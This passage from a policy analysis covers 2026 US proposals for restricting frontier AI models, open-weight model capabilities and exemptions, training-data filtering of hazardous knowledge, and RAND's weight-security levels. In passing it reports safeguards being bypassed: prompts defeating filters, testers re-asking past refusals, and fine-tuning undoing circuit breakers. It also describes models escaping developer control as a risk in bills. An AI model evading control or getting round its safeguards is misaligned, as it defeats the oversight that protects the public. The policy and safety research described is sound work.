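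The word "licensing" is also partly misleading. Under a licensing system, a product stays off the market until an agency approves it, so officials can block it by doing nothing. Under Trump's order, a developer may release its model unless officials act, and they need a legal basis to do so. However, an applicant for an export licence gets written reasons before a refusal and a chance to respond, while the order guarantees developers neither. Dean Ball, the former administration adviser, has argued that the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules since Mythos, as Roytburg and Nolan report.

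Companies may have their own reasons to join the review, so participation alone does not prove coercion. An essay in Just Security points out that industries often accept voluntary regulation out of self-interest. A developer that has been through the review can tell customers so and has a say in who becomes a trusted partner. Ropes & Gray expects that broad participation could make the review a normal standard of care and put informal pressure on any company that stays out. That pressure would come partly from customers and competitors, and could continue even if officials made no further threats.

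Outside organisations have less choice than the developers. A hospital or security firm that is not among the trusted partners has no published criteria to meet and no procedure for appeal. In Conner's most alarming hypothetical, officials secretly approve the Republican National Committee for early access before an election but leave out the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the order contains no rule against it, and a secret list would make it hard to detect.

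Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model. Like De Mooy, he objects to the lack of public rules, and he wants Congress to give the government a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. A developer could then refuse an official's informal request and wait for a formal order that it could challenge in court.

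## What powers has Congress considered?

Members of Congress have proposed clearer powers over AI models since 2024. Some bills would extend export law to cover AI models or their use over the internet. Others would require audits of the largest developers, and the most recent of these would also let officials stop a dangerous model. By mid-October 2026 Congress had not passed a federal AI law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

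### Extending export law

Representative Michael McCaul and three colleagues introduced the *ENFORCE Act* in May 2024. McCaul argued that BIS could stop shipments of advanced chips but "lacks the clear legal authority to control the export of AI systems" (quoted in WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*). The bill counted weights as part of an AI system and covered systems whose abilities posed a serious risk to national security. Its examples of such abilities were making weapons of mass destruction much easier to obtain, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many targets, and evading human control through deception.

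The bill covered dangerous abilities even where safeguards blocked them, so a developer could not have escaped it by adding filters. It also covered abilities that someone could foreseeably add by modifying the system. Officials could have acted before any test confirmed the danger if they could reasonably expect a system to have such abilities, for example because similar models had unexpectedly developed them. These definitions were temporary, and the Commerce Department would have had a year to replace them by regulation.

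The bill would have let the president require Americans to get a licence to export a covered system or to perform services relating to one. Answering a foreign customer's prompts is arguably such a service, so officials would not have had to prove that the model left its server. The bill set no time limit on controls and created no way to appeal them. Emergency-powers law protects informational materials, but the bill would have removed that protection wherever ECRA's licensing power controlled their export. This would have weakened one of Legion's later arguments. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 3, but the bill went no further and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

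Representative Mike Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would address use more directly by adding "remote access" to the activities that the Commerce Department can control under ECRA. The bill defines this as access by a foreign person, over a network, to an item under U.S. export jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's physical location (*Congressional Record*, 2026). The commerce secretary must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

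This definition can apply even when the user and the model are both in the United States. A Canadian in Chicago who uses a model on a server in Virginia is in a different place from the model, so officials could require a licence without arguing that each answer releases the technology. A company could still object that sending prompts is not "access" to the weights, but that objection is weaker than it was in June 2026 because the definition refers to "use of the item".

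The bill's supporters talked mostly about Chinese companies renting American chips. One of them, Representative Michael Baumgartner, told the House that the bill covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but its text is not limited to those countries. A commerce secretary could use it to repeat the June order against British hospitals and Canadian programmers, with a much firmer legal basis. The secretary would have to tell two congressional committees about planned regulations but would not need their approval.

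The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where Policy Soup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed it in June. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse too.

### From audits to emergency orders

On June 4, 2026, eight days before the order against Anthropic, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Trahan wrote that Mythos's cyber abilities had persuaded her to support it, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Under the draft, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire auditors licensed by CAISI. Developers would also have to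 publish a safety report by the time they release a new model.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes fines of up to $1 million a day and court injunctions for violations, but lists no power to suspend a model because it is dangerous. Officials could sue a developer for launching without a report, but they would have no emergency power to stop the launch if the developer had filed its report and passed its audit.

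In July, after the Fable 5 shutdown, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). This version includes an emergency power that would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

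The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this in one of a few ways, such as helping with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. "Imminent" means present or impending. Read literally, this definition would require the secretary to show that the risk, not the disaster, is about to arise, and a launch date could be enough.

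The secretary could start by issuing a provisional order based only on a preliminary determination. He would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. The developer could ask for a hearing within the department, where the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. To continue the restriction, he would have to issue a final order with written findings. That order would last 90 days, and he could renew it on new findings.

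A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Before a final order was issued, courts could review a provisional order only on claims that the power itself was unconstitutional. A shutdown as short as Fable 5's could therefore begin and end without a judge considering the evidence.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop them from using export law to bypass the procedure, but only when they cited such a risk as their reason. Lutnick's letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, which a future secretary could claim is a different reason.

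Neither version requires developers to get government approval before launch. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closer. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before release and hand over the weights on request. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much wider measure, a ban on "superintelligence".

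### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had shared its own draft bill with a few congressional offices before Politico published it on October 16. Under the bill, outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department but paid by the developers, would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model's release or use, but officials could not block a model without a judge's order.

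The draft uses the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, 50 casualties and $1 billion, but the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft would bar all other federal agencies from suspending a model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, nevertheless said that it would not replace export controls. These statements may be compatible, since BIS belongs to the Commerce Department, but it is unclear whether the department could avoid the judge by sending another is-informed letter.

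| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides, and on what showing | Time limit | Appeal | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act | Dangerous abilities, found or expected | President and Commerce; no standard of proof | None | None created | Weights and related services |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign access to an item whose use is risky | Commerce secretary; use "could pose a serious risk" | None | None created | Remote use; ECRA already covers exports of weights |
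| Great American AI Act (draft) | A large developer breaks audit or reporting rules | Court, at the request of federal or state attorneys general | Set by the court | Through the courts | No emergency power over weights or use |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations and an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary; preliminary determination, then written findings | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Department hearing, then federal court after a final order | Weights, hosted use and internal use |
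| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | None reported | Through the courts | Release and use, including internal use |

### A model ten days from launch

Suppose an American company has trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to give the public online access to it on March 10. On February 28, government testers find that the model can shut down the networks of a large hospital chain without human help, and that a simple prompt defeats its filters. Officials ask the company to delay the launch, but it refuses.

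Under the Remote Access Security Act, the commerce secretary could determine that use of the model poses a serious risk and require a licence for foreign users. The act authorizes BIS to regulate but does not itself ban anything, so BIS would need regulations in place. If it had none, it could issue them within the ten days, because ECRA exempts it from the usual public comment period. BIS could then restrict foreign customers in Toronto and foreign nationals in Chicago without proving an export or a release. In June 2026, it was unclear whether BIS could do this.

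The company could still launch to Americans on March 10, and an American criminal could use the same prompt to attack a hospital. If the company could not check its users' nationality by then, it would have to keep everyone out, as Anthropic did.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could stop the whole launch. He would have to give reasons linking the test result to serious injury to more than 50 people, or to $1 billion in damage. Suppose he gives the company until March 5 to repair its filters, then issues a provisional order that lets only vetted security teams use the model. On March 8, the company asks for a hearing, and he must decide by April 7. If he upholds the order on April 7, he has until April 14 to issue a final one. A final order issued on April 14 would last until July 13. The company could go to court once he issues the final order.

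In June, officials had no clear power to restrict American users or to allow access based on purpose instead of nationality. The FRONTIER Act would give officials both powers and require them to tell the company what would end the restriction. But Amazon's finding about Fable 5 might not have met the bill's test, because Anthropic reported that weaker public models could reproduce it.

### Too much power, or too little?

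Safety advocates objected that officials could almost never use the power in Anthropic's draft. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, said the department would have to explain why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would not defer to its view. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, but would not be instructed to consider how leaving it available would harm the public.

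Cimino replied that courts should apply a meaningful standard because officials could abuse the power to halt a model, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, was not satisfied and argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that officials should be able to take a model down first and argue later, since some AI accidents would be irreversible.

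Charlie Bullock of LawAI also found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but saw a possible reason: that act's emergency power and broad power to write rules are the ones a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. The June shutdown supports letting officials issue a fast order, because Anthropic did not withdraw Fable 5 when they asked. It also supports an early hearing before a judge, because officials then gave little public evidence for their order. A bill could let the secretary act at once and require him to justify the order in court within days, but none of these proposals does both.

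Industry critics worried more about how many companies a law would cover. David Sacks said that a lower threshold for frontier models could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). Anthropic based the draft on a framework it published in June (Anthropic, 2026), which set the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. But the framework would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending, which would exempt most start-ups. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no such financial test, although training a model with 10^26 operations is expensive.

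Mowshowitz criticized the casualty threshold as too high, pointing out that the Hugging Face break-in caused neither 50 casualties nor $1 billion in damage. That matters less for an emergency order, which depends on what a model might do next, than for a rule that applies only after harm occurs. Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the figures from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He added that the draft already required developers to report a model that breaks out and gains access to outside systems.

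The civil-liberties objections concern searches and speech. Bullock thought the draft's rules on auditors' access to company information had problems under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. Orders against publishing weights could also raise free-speech objections. The Great American AI Act draft would have directed the Commerce Department to study whether officials pressure AI companies to limit expression, but Obernolte and Trahan left the study out of the FRONTIER Act. Their bill lets developers challenge the emergency power in court as unconstitutional, even while a provisional order is in effect.

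The widest dispute is over state law. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), consumer and AI-safety groups including Consumer Reports and Encode urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, and Calvin thought it would also stop states from suspending a dangerous model themselves. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's AI safety law, questioned whether the draft met Anthropic's own condition that federal law be at least as strong as its June framework.

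Cimino promised to rewrite that part so that states kept a role in setting evaluator standards and regulating how developers shut models down. He also noted that some members of Congress would not support a bill that left state regulation untouched. Obernolte and Trahan had already narrowed their own version. Their June draft would have overridden all state laws aimed at AI model development for three years. The restriction in the FRONTIER Act covers only disclosure, audits and incident reports, but it has no expiry date.

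Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that the bill might let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators also discussed sending government auditors to test companies' products, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). On September 14 President Trump said existing law gave the government adequate tools, which suggested he would not sign such a bill.

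## Can controls reach models whose weights are published?

So far the U.S. government has left published weights out of its controls on advanced models. The January 2025 export rule excluded them. The voluntary review that officials set up in 2026 does not cover open-weight models either, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

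### Reasons for the exemption

Officials have not published the rules of the review, so outsiders have to infer why they exempted open models. Dahlkamp and colleagues say the administration wants to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the technology race with China. They add that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. While that gap lasts, tests of closed models can give early warning, which is why NTIA chose monitoring in 2024.

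The exemption also fits the AI Action Plan, the White House's July 2025 statement of AI policy. The administration cited the benefits of open models for start-ups, data privacy and academic research. It also saw a strategic benefit, because an open model used worldwide can become a standard, and it wanted that standard to be American. The plan let developers choose between open and closed release. The administration also asked CAISI to test leading models for national security risks, so it was not assuming that every model is safe to publish.

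Controls are also hard to enforce because officials cannot recall published weights and have little power over foreign developers. In January 2025 BIS put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. The listing did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.2 in June 2026, or Americans from downloading it.

### The incentive to publish

Suppose two American companies finish equally capable models in September 2026. One plans to sell access over the internet. It can expect officials to ask it to enter the review, and BIS could send it an export-control letter. The other posts its weights for download and faces no review, even though, unlike the first company, it could not withdraw its model after release.

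This incentive is probably weak for the leading companies, which would lose far more revenue by giving away their best model than by waiting a month. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept their strongest models closed. The incentive matters more to a company slightly behind them that was already considering open release.

The exemption's boundary is also unclear. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16 and published the weights on July 27. An American company that did the same would have a closed model for 11 days, and no published account of the framework explains whether the company should submit the model for review.

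BIS could narrow the exemption in the export rules to exclude the weights of models that reach a given level of ability in tests, as it has done for certain encryption software and firearm files. American developers would then need permission to publish those weights, which would revive a constitutional dispute from the 1990s.

### Are weights speech?

The government then required a licence to post encryption software on the internet, since people abroad could download it. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish its source code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court in California ruled for him, two to one. The majority reasoned that the First Amendment protects source code because cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The licence requirement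 was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. Courts allow such restraints only with strict safeguards, but under the encryption rules officials could refuse a licence on broad national-security grounds, had no firm deadline for a final decision, and did not have to defend a refusal in court.

The ruling never became binding precedent because the appeals court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules to let people publish encryption source code if they notified officials, and the case ended without a final decision on the old rules.

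Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech even though most people cannot read it. The court compared code to a musical score, which communicates to musicians. But it added that code also makes a computer do things, and that the government may regulate this function if the restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdens no more speech than necessary. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules met that test. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order that barred a magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but found that the order targeted what the program did.

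Weights resemble source code in some ways, but they are closer to object code, on which the *Bernstein* majority declined to rule. An automated calculation produces them, and a person learns almost nothing by reading through a trillion numbers. A developer explains its ideas in a technical report and publishes the weights so that others can run the model. But researchers do exchange weights to study how models work, and the musical score in *Junger* was also unreadable to most people. Courts have not yet chosen between these comparisons.

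If weights count as speech, the reasoning in *Bernstein* would require a restriction on publishing them to have clear criteria, deadlines and prompt access to a judge. An is-informed letter under the Export Control Reform Act would probably fail, because the act shields BIS from most judicial review. The FRONTIER Act has the criteria and deadlines but might not give developers access to a judge soon enough. Under *Junger*, the government would also have to show that the restriction does some good. That is harder to show if anyone can download an equally capable model from a Chinese company, either now or a few months later.

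### How far behind are open-weight models?

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

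1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI uses the results of many models to estimate each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ), then looks for earlier American models with about the same ability as the new one. On its published scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. By that measure, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

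In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old, but CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

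CAISI also tested GLM-5.2, which its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls probably the most capable open-weight model when released in June. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), using 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. Attacking one of these networks, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The overall figures below come from CAISI and the hacking figures from AISI.

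| Open-weight model | Ability | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The lag in hacking had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so it was shrinking. AISI thinks its tests slightly understate what open models can do, because it did not tune its set-up for them.

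Kimi K3 upset these estimates in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that U.S. companies and policymakers had taken comfort in a lead of six to 12 months. K3 then beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a ranking of models' text answers by the evaluator Arena, and led in frontend coding. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later, put K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. The testers asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3 also lagged in mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

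The joint assessment does not give the lag in months. In the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model of any kind to do that, in April. K3, an open-weight model, followed within about four months, though it was much less reliable than the best closed models. The simulated network had no active defenders, so one success does not show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

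The newest figure is shorter still. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days. On a separate index of general ability, it was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. The 93-day figure comes from a commercial index, so it is not directly comparable with CAISI's eight months.

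All these figures give the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, not the time until an open model matches today's best closed model. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If such jumps are hard to copy, the next lag could be longer.

### What a lead of a few months allows

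AISI describes the lead as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Commey's formula for a head start shows how much the length of that lead matters. In his baseline with an unlimited window, defenders need three months on average, attackers wait just over a year on average for a substitute, and defenders finish first 81% of the time. That falls to 70% if attackers wait seven months on average and 57% if they wait four. If they wait three, each side is equally likely to finish first.

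An open model that catches up with closed models may also be much cheaper to use. AISI estimates that a long run in the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Safeguards did little to hinder the testers. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

The lead lasts only while the leading developers keep their weights private. If an American company published the weights of a model as good as the best closed ones, the lead would end that day, and under the 2026 exemption officials would not have reviewed the model first. With a lead of three to seven months, a month of testing before such a release could be above or below the break-even point in the earlier worked example.

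The effect of a longer period of access for trusted partners only also depends on how Chinese developers catch up. If they mainly train on the answers of American models, they cannot start until they have access, so the delay would postpone the release of an equivalent open model. If they rely on their own research, the delay would not change their schedule, but American customers would still have to wait. Both routes probably contribute, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much each does.

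### Chinese models in American companies

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy. Their Republican chairmen published the report on November 20 after a seven-month investigation. Part of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the tokens in OpenRouter's American requests in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The true share could be higher, because the data exclude companies that run models on their own machines, or lower, because OpenRouter's customers may be unusually willing to try different models.

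The committees looked closely at three companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families, and Anysphere built the model behind its coding tool Cursor on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. All three told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Uren notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

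These findings support the argument that restricting American open models would push customers towards Chinese ones. They also show that an exemption is not enough to prevent this. American developers have been free to publish weights throughout, yet the committees concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on price and performance. They recommended a national programme to build one. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the programme would combine public computing power, shared testing facilities, and lawful access to leading American models for training.

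The chairmen also want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from buying them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The government has already barred DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies.

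A ban of this kind can reach published weights because it works on organisations that have contracts or grants to lose, but it does not stop a criminal from using the same file. It also depends on buyers knowing what they are running. A federal contractor that used Cursor's own model might not realise that Moonshot had trained the model it was built on. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, so political pressure can change a company's choice before a ban exists.

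Uren found the report vague about the security risks of these models. The committees warned that ordinary tests might miss problems, but he thought that was true of any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything its models produce as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering. These precautions address the risk that a model harms the company using it, but not the risk that someone else uses the model to attack the company.

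China could restrict the supply of open-weight models. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. But AsiaOne reported that it exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Until the final rules take effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies. Inc. Russia reports that this requirement covers open-weight models but not weights already published, such as Kimi K3's, and that it was unclear whether K3.1 Pro would need registration. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4.

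Like Washington, Beijing can therefore control weights only before they are public. If it used the new rules to hold back Chinese releases, the next open equivalent of an American model would arrive later, so an American delay would achieve more.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data before it publishes a model. Anyone who holds the weights can train away the model's refusals, but they would have to teach it any subject that was left out.

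O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the text. For the others, they first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, which caught about 8% of the main training text. In the strictest version, they dropped every flagged document. In a milder version, they used a small language model to check the flagged documents meant for the last phase of training and restored those that looked harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

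To measure the effect, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test on subjects close to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while random guessing among four options scores 25%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they had the model rate each answer separately so that it could not compare them. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

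The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects, but the models still did not learn much of it. Attackers had typically needed only several hundred steps to undo earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. It failed after ordinary further training on Wikipedia articles, but the same training made no difference to the filtered models.

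An attacker could go further, since the retraining took 17 hours on two chips and a longer attempt would still be cheap. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material is the greater obstacle, because the test and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. A state could easily afford that, but a lone attacker might not.

Filtering also fails when the model can look things up. The filtered models answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, as a web search might. Circuit breaking resisted this, which is a reason to use both, but none of the defences worked against retraining combined with supplied passages. The experiment was also limited because the models were small and weaker than other open models of their size, and multiple-choice questions reveal little about whether a model could help someone in a laboratory. Filtering also doesn't seem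 to work against general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, that do not depend on particular facts.

Moonshot tried the method on hacking, with a much larger model. It made K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, a great deal of additional training. Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during this training (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company traced the rise to security material in the general training text and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

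Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each model received a program such as the Linux kernel, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The version without the removal succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released model on 81%. Kimi K3 had succeeded on 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the unfiltered version's improvement over K3.

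Moonshot told reporters that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and by its own figures it succeeded. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have been stronger than DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test, but the released version is slightly weaker. By the marginal-risk standard, publishing it added little, although a model that exploits four out of five recent flaws is still a serious tool for an attacker. Moonshot designed and ran the test itself, and it tested the released model before anyone had tried to train the missing skills back in.

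Two differences may explain why filtering worked so much better for biology. First, O'Brien and colleagues removed the material before training began, while Moonshot started from a model that had already learned some hacking. Second, the facts relevant to biological weapons appear in a small share of documents, while exploiting a software flaw draws on the same understanding of programs that developers want their models to have, so a model with no ability to hack might also be poor at coding.

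Filtering hinders defenders, who need the same skills to find flaws in their own software. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old programs that rarely get a security review. As a compromise, a developer could publish a filtered model and give security teams it has vetted hosted access to an unfiltered version. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for biology, in which a hosted model would consult a restricted database only for trusted users. Officials would need a comparison like Moonshot's from each developer to judge how much protection the filtered version gives, and Maier proposes asking for one.

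## Can restricted weights be protected from theft and copying?

Keeping weights private preserves a developer's lead only while nobody else obtains them. Someone who stole the weights would have the whole model, perhaps months before an open-weight equivalent appeared, and could remove its safeguards. A rival can also gain some of a model's abilities without the weights by training another model on its answers.

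### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, describes what it would take to prevent theft. It focuses on weights because they are valuable and comparatively easy to guard. Stealing them avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4. A file of several terabytes is also easier to monitor than a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorise.

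The researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers had already used against other targets. They then defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
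| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Standard security products, limits on access, logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption in transit, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that hinders copying, two independent layers of defence |
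| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside network connection, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The extra layers matter because attackers can keep trying. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting past each layer, and the layers fail independently. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 85% with two layers, 15% with four and 0.1% with eight. Real layers are less independent, since an employee may already be past several of them. An attacker could also bypass the layers around the main copy of the weights by stealing a forgotten copy from a poorly protected machine.

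RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a major state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others considered that limit unnecessary or impractical. To ease this conflict, RAND suggested software that lets employees work with the weights without being able to copy them.

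RAND concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is designed to withstand an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A developer would keep the weights in "enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no connection to the outside world. The links out of an enclave would physically carry too little data for anyone to remove the weights through them. Current AI chips lack some of the protections the draft requires, and manufacturers need years to add them.

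The draft network is for training models and using them internally, not for serving customers. RAND likewise thought developers needed more research before they could run a public service at SL5. A company that sells access to its best model over the internet therefore has no established way to protect the model's weights against a major state's most determined effort to steal them.

### Where American developers stand

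The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that companies do not publicly state which level they have reached. The speaker estimated that most leading developers had nearly finished SL2 and were moving into SL3, and that the most advanced might have begun on SL4. If so, their defences were designed more to stop criminals than intelligence services.

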